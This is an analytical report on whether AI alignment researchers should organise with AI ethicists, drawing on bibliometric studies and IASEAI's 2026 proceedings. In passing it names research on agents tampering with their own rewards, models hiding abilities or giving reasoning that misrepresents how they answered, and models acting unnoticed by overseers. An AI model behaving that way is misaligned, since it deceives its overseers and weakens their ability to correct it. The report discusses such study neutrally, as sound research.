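If a joint association blurred alignment, referees without a common standard might accept a weak proof because it looked impressive, or reject a good one because the author hadn't interviewed any users. Authors who never cited each other would waste time rediscovering results. A minister who asked for an alignment researcher's advice might be referred to a privacy expert.

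The two fields use different kinds of evidence. *Whose Safety?* used a language model to code the abstracts of 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Automated measurements appeared in 93.8% of the safety papers and 68.5% of the ethics papers. Studies of people appeared in 1.1% and 10.5%, respectively, and audits in 0.4% and 4.9%.

The largest gap is in mentions of harm to people or social groups, which appear in about 78% of the ethics abstracts and 11% of the safety abstracts. But the study defined ethics papers as research on harm to people and groups, so much of that gap comes from the definition. The differences in method are more convincing, and they matter for organising peer review. A benchmark specialist may not know how many interviews a study needs, and an interview specialist may not notice that a benchmark's questions were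 in the model's training data.

### Who works with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model also classified as relevant. About 45% of these had only safety keywords, 46% had only ethics keywords and 9.5% had both.

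Among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If researchers chose co-authors regardless of field, the figure would be about half.

Roytburg and Miller describe this as collaboration between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. However, 51% of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields. The study's other percentages suggest what happened to them. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. So for every 100 collaborations across the divide, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

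(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This matches the headline figure exactly, which leaves no room for a third group of mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller apparently either assigned the mixed authors to one side, in which case many of the "exclusive" researchers weren't exclusive, or left them out, in which case the figure excludes the people most likely to connect the fields. The divide is probably real but narrower than 83.1% suggests, although a single keyword is weak evidence that someone works in both fields.

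The study's claim that the links between the fields are fragile has less support. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethicists, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of these connections. When they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people co-author papers with many others, as in most sciences.

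The share of researcher pairs connected by a short chain is a better sign of separation. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were random, a noticeable but not very large difference.

None of this shows whether researchers in the two fields read each other's work. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because people cite papers for many reasons, including to attack them. But an alignment researcher could learn a lot from ethicists without writing a paper with one. So the evidence for blurring is weakest on citations.

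### Which problems the two fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety papers. Their 1,770 ethics papers were the complete proceedings of the two main ethics conferences, the AAAI/ACM conference and FAccT, from 2018 onwards. No refereed conference was devoted only to AI safety, so they collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the work of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One author read each title and abstract and assigned it up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

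They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, though usually with different questions in mind.

| Shared risk | What ethicists usually study | What safety researchers usually study |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained decisions | Whether the people affected get an explanation they can use | What happens inside a model, so that developers can monitor and control it |
| Wrong requirements | Misunderstandings between people and systems, and biases that appear in use | Mistakes about what a system should do or is able to do |
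| Poor benchmarks | Whether tests capture fair outcomes | Whether tests capture robustness, misuse and uncontrolled abilities |
| Weak governance | Who is liable when something goes wrong | Whether a system stays reliable throughout its life |
| Undisclosed data | Where the data came from, and whether it includes copyrighted or abusive material | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
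| Changing data | Whether a system remains fair | Whether it still performs well |
| Malicious use | Impersonation, unethical commands and, more recently, attacks on models | Attacks that bypass a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data |

Other problems belonged almost entirely to one field. Ethicists studied workplace management by algorithm, data collection without consent, environmental inequity and the lack of ways to challenge automated decisions. Safety researchers studied agents that tamper with their own rewards, systems that improve themselves and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer. Many of these safety topics are central to alignment, so an ethicist would often be a poor referee for alignment research.

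The remedies overlapped most on learning what people value. A joint project could combine ethicists' ways of finding out what different groups want with alignment researchers' ways of training a model on what people prefer. But safety researchers hardly ever involved the people a system affects in its design, whereas ethicists often did.

The study may overstate the overlap. It classified everything at the two ethics conferences as ethics, so a safety researcher who presented a paper on attacking language models at one of them would be counted as an ethicist studying malicious use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that abstracts in the two fields had become more alike over time, mainly because safety abstracts had moved closer to ethics ones. They warn that AI writing tools might be part of the reason, because the tools make everyone's prose more similar.

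Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) had earlier argued in *AI Safety for Everyone* that safety is broader than its critics and many of its supporters think. They searched two databases of scholarly papers in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found. The largest of their eight groups dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a blurred image given to a program that reads X-rays. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included work on whether an agent would let people correct it.

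They conclude that people shouldn't have to care about extinction to count as safety researchers. Requiring this would put off engineers who make today's systems more reliable, and people who doubt predictions of extinction might resist sensible safety measures.

This is a good argument for a broad safety association, but the review can't show how large the alignment field is. Its search terms included "robust", which engineers use for many kinds of ordinary reliability. It also left out the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where alignment researchers published much of their work. The review does show that many people could join a safety association without any interest in alignment.

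### What IASEAI published in 2026

IASEAI's proceedings are a useful test because its referees chose the papers. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference for 2026 contain 58 papers, and the table sorts the 25 whose first authors fall alphabetically between Li and Scher. Each paper is counted in the first category in the table that its title fits. The counts are rough estimates made for this report from titles alone, not IASEAI's figures.

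| Category | A title fits if it is about | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether a model pursues the goals that its designers or users intend | 1 | Tests of frontier models for stealth and situational awareness |
| Policy | Laws, official approval, international agreements, companies' safety policies, government control or public opinion on any of these | 6 | A proposed treaty against building superintelligence too early |
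| Ethics | Fairness, privacy, power, the environment or what people want from automation | 7 | Detecting bias in content that mixes media |
| Applications | One particular use, such as medicine, driving or public services | 5 | A survival model for foot complications in diabetic patients |
| Other technical safety | Any other way to measure or prevent harm | 5 | How fine-tuning affects a model's safeguards |
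| None of these | Safety and ethics research itself | 1 | Roytburg and Miller's study |

Other readers might classify some of these papers differently. A stricter reader might put a paper on the official approval of AI products under technical safety. A more generous one might count the paper on fine-tuning and another on guardrails for generative AI as alignment, which would give alignment three of the 25 papers, the same as other technical safety and still fewer than policy, ethics or applications.

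The other 33 papers could easily include several more on alignment, but IASEAI is clearly not where most alignment researchers publish. AAAI's 2025 alignment track had roughly 65 papers, more than IASEAI's entire proceedings.

The mix is fairly even, with six papers on alignment and other technical safety and seven on ethics. IASEAI has published both communities in one volume, which may have been difficult given how they talked about each other in 2023.

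Two of the papers show how much its referees have to cover, and few people could review both well. The diabetes paper predicts complications in Ontario patients after they leave hospital, allowing for the possibility that some may die of something else first. A referee can check its predictions against what happened to real patients. The paper on stealth and situational awareness deals with whether a model could act without its overseers noticing, and whether it understands its own circumstances, such as being in a test. Nobody has a set of past cases of advanced models escaping oversight to check the results against, so a referee has to judge whether an artificial task is a good stand-in for a situation that may not have happened yet.

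### What alignment researchers could gain

The best reason to join safety with ethics is that some of the harms they address have the same cause. Suppose a company cuts a month of testing to release a model before a competitor does. Its staff may miss that the model hides some of its abilities and that it gives worse medical advice to people who write in dialect. A rule that guaranteed time for independent tests would help with both problems.

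Work in one field sometimes causes a problem that the other studies. *Whose Safety?* found papers showing that alignment training and filters for toxic language can harm speakers of African American English. For example, a filter that mistakes ordinary phrases in the dialect for abuse would teach a model to avoid them. This is a failure of alignment by almost any definition, because the designers never wanted it. Yet the researchers who documented such harms usually described and published them as ethics. Only three of the 254 papers on race in the study described racial harm in the language of safety.

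But researchers can work on such problems together without belonging to the same association. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting from shared problems and hope that closer communities will follow. They mention IASEAI as a promising example but didn't study whether its members collaborate more than non-members do.

A joint association could also make alignment researchers easier to trust. Critics say that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and attracting investors and staff. That accusation is harder to make against a body that refuses gifts from companies and has well-known critics of the industry on its Council. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* describes the value of "surprising validators", people whose views don't fit either camp. When Margaret Mitchell, an ethicist, says nobody should build fully autonomous agents, other ethicists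 may listen in a way they wouldn't to Max Tegmark.

This works only while other ethicists still see her as one of them. If they thought IASEAI included ethicists only for appearance, her support would count for less. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn more generally about people who mention the other side's concerns to protect themselves from criticism and then carry on as before.

A common message is also harder for politicians to dismiss, because experts arguing about which danger matters give a minister who would rather do nothing a good excuse. Stuart Russell told IASEAI's first conference that humanity could have safe and ethical AI or no AI at all, and was currently pursuing a third option, according to Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*. The Center for AI Policy's representative reported that many other speakers there agreed that AI was advancing faster than governments'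 means of managing its risks.

People with different priorities can all support such statements because they leave the details open. "Binding safety standards" could mean requiring companies to test their models for racial bias, for signs of deception or for both. If regulators had money for only one, the association would have to choose which to support, and some members might find that they had endorsed a campaign for the one they considered less important.

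A Council with people from both sides could negotiate such choices before governments ask about them. This is probably the most useful thing a joint body could do that separate ones would find difficult. But it depends on who its members are, and those the CDAC Network named come mostly from ethics and policy.

### What they could lose

The clearest danger is that a small alignment group inside a large association might have to rely on referees who know little about alignment. Roytburg and Miller note that IASEAI's call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They see this as a sign of a deep divide between the two fields, and want joint tracks with referees from both.

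Separate tracks may still be needed to keep the reviews competent. An ethicist and a mathematician won't necessarily review a proof better than two mathematicians. The Society for Risk Analysis has mixed disciplines since 1980 without requiring everyone to use the same methods. But if each track has its own referees, authors and audience, the association starts to look like two separate societies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "compartmentalized coexistence", and warn that both fields can then neglect problems that lie between them.

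A sensible compromise would use mixed panels only for papers that make claims in both fields. A paper on whether alignment training harms speakers of a dialect needs one referee who understands the training and another who understands the dialect, but a theorem about when an agent will accept correction needs two referees who can check it.

Work on other safety topics could dilute alignment, as could work on ethics. *Whose Safety?* found that 28 of its 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrusted models, deceptive models, dangerous abilities or biological risks. Research on training methods and human oversight of AI was much more common, and much of it counts as alignment. But the dangers that worry many alignment researchers most are already a tiny part of what conferences publish as safety, and an association for safety alone wouldn't change that.

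Advocacy raises a different problem. Purdue University describes IASEAI's mission as both promoting research and shaping policy. In 2026 IASEAI published tests of advanced models in the same volume as a proposal for a treaty against superintelligence. A journalist could easily report the proposal as IASEAI's position, and a sceptical official could wonder whether an association that wanted a treaty would have published tests that found nothing alarming.

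Referees can accept a policy paper because it is well argued, without agreeing with it, and IASEAI could print a notice saying so. It would do more to separate publication from endorsement by giving its editors fixed terms and barring the Council from dismissing them over what they publish. Conservation biologists disagreed over advocacy even though they already had a society and a common purpose. IASEAI joins safety and ethics, two fields already in dispute, so it has even more reason to settle these rules early.

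The last danger is that one field absorbs the other, and both have some reason to fear being absorbed. Ethicists can point to the growth in safety papers. *Whose Safety?* counts 34 accepted at conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Alignment researchers can point to the ethicists on IASEAI's Council and to the table, where only one of the 25 papers is clearly about alignment.

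The publication figures are somewhat reassuring for ethicists. The same conferences accepted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, and the ethicists' share rose from 4.6% to 6.0% while safety was growing much faster. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, however, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. These figures don't cover jobs, grants or politicians' attention, where ethicists complain most of losing out.

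Alignment researchers seem to be a minority in IASEAI, so they are more likely to be outvoted. The association could reserve some Council seats for each field and let that field's members elect who fills them, though someone would then have to decide who counts as an alignment researcher.

### Boundary-work

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn gave the name "boundary-work" to the way scientists describe science to set it apart from other activities. They usually have something to gain, such as authority, money or freedom from interference. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science differently depending on which rivals he wanted to exclude. He stressed that it was useful and testable against facts when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he compared it with engineering.

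The Alignment Journal's editors similarly set alignment apart from other fields. They require claims that outlast any one model, which makes alignment sound more theoretical than ordinary machine learning, and precision, which makes it sound more like a hard science than softer subjects do. Both requirements are reasonable, but they also protect the journal's reputation among academics.

Researchers who count papers also have to decide what counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller included work on robustness and explainability, while *Whose Safety?* put most of it in a separate class. Someone who studies why a medical program made a diagnosis could therefore count as a safety researcher in the first study but not in the second. *Whose Safety?* uses AI companies' narrow definition of safety because it affects which risks they act on. Its claim that safety overtook ethics in 2025 depends partly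 on that definition.

Gieryn's idea is a reason to ask who benefits from a boundary and who would have to enforce it, even if some boundaries are legitimate. A referee who can't follow a proof, for example, shouldn't review it. Ethicists could compete for money meant for alignment if IASEAI's Council decided that alignment included fairness. If a new alignment society excluded fairness, people who study how training harms dialect speakers might have to take their work elsewhere.

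### Three ways to organise

Alignment researchers could put their effort into a joint association like IASEAI, found their own society, or form a section inside a larger body such as AAAI.

| | Joint association | Separate society | Section in a larger body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews alignment papers | Referees from several fields, unless alignment has its own track | Alignment researchers | Alignment researchers, if the section chooses its own referees |
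| Who speaks for alignment | The association, after balancing it against other concerns | The society's own officers | The section's officers, within limits set by the parent body |
| Contact with ethicists | Frequent, if they attend the same sessions | Only when somebody arranges it | Depends on whether the parent body has ethicists |
| Cost of starting | Low, because IASEAI already exists | High, since it needs its own rules, officers and money | Low, if the parent body agrees |
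| Main danger | Alignment becomes a small minority | A narrow group decides what counts as alignment | The parent body can close or neglect it |

Suppose a government wants to know whether a company's tests would catch a model that was hiding its abilities. IASEAI could answer, and could add that the company should also test for discrimination. But its Council would first have to find people with the right expertise, and there might be few. A separate alignment society could name three experts the same day. If an ethics society then told the government that hidden abilities were a distraction, officials would face the same dispute between safety and ethics as in 2023.

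A section could also name experts quickly, but it might need the parent body's permission before criticising a company or proposing a law. AAAI's size and age would give the section's answer more weight than a new society's.

AAAI doesn't have such a section yet, but its conference has a special track, which the dblp bibliography's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026) lists under its own heading. A track has authors and referees but no members or officers, so it can improve how alignment papers are reviewed without giving anyone a vote. Its scope isn't very clearly defined either. Of the first two papers listed, one is about making language models more aware of risk and the other is about explainable AI, which many alignment researchers would consider a neighbouring field.

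ACM's special interest groups, which have their own members and elected officers, could be a model for a fuller arrangement. An alignment section organized this way could review its own papers, and its members could still meet other AI researchers at the same conference. It would need enough members to fill its committees and a parent body that wanted it.

IASEAI could also create a section for alignment researchers, who would choose their own referees and a few Council members, while the whole association campaigned on matters that both sides had agreed. This would address most of the worries about expertise and absorption, and it would be cheaper than a new society. It would do less to address the worry about advocacy, because theorists who didn't want to campaign would still belong to an association that did. Ethicists could reasonably ask for their own section, and the association would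 then have to find enough joint work to justify keeping the two together.
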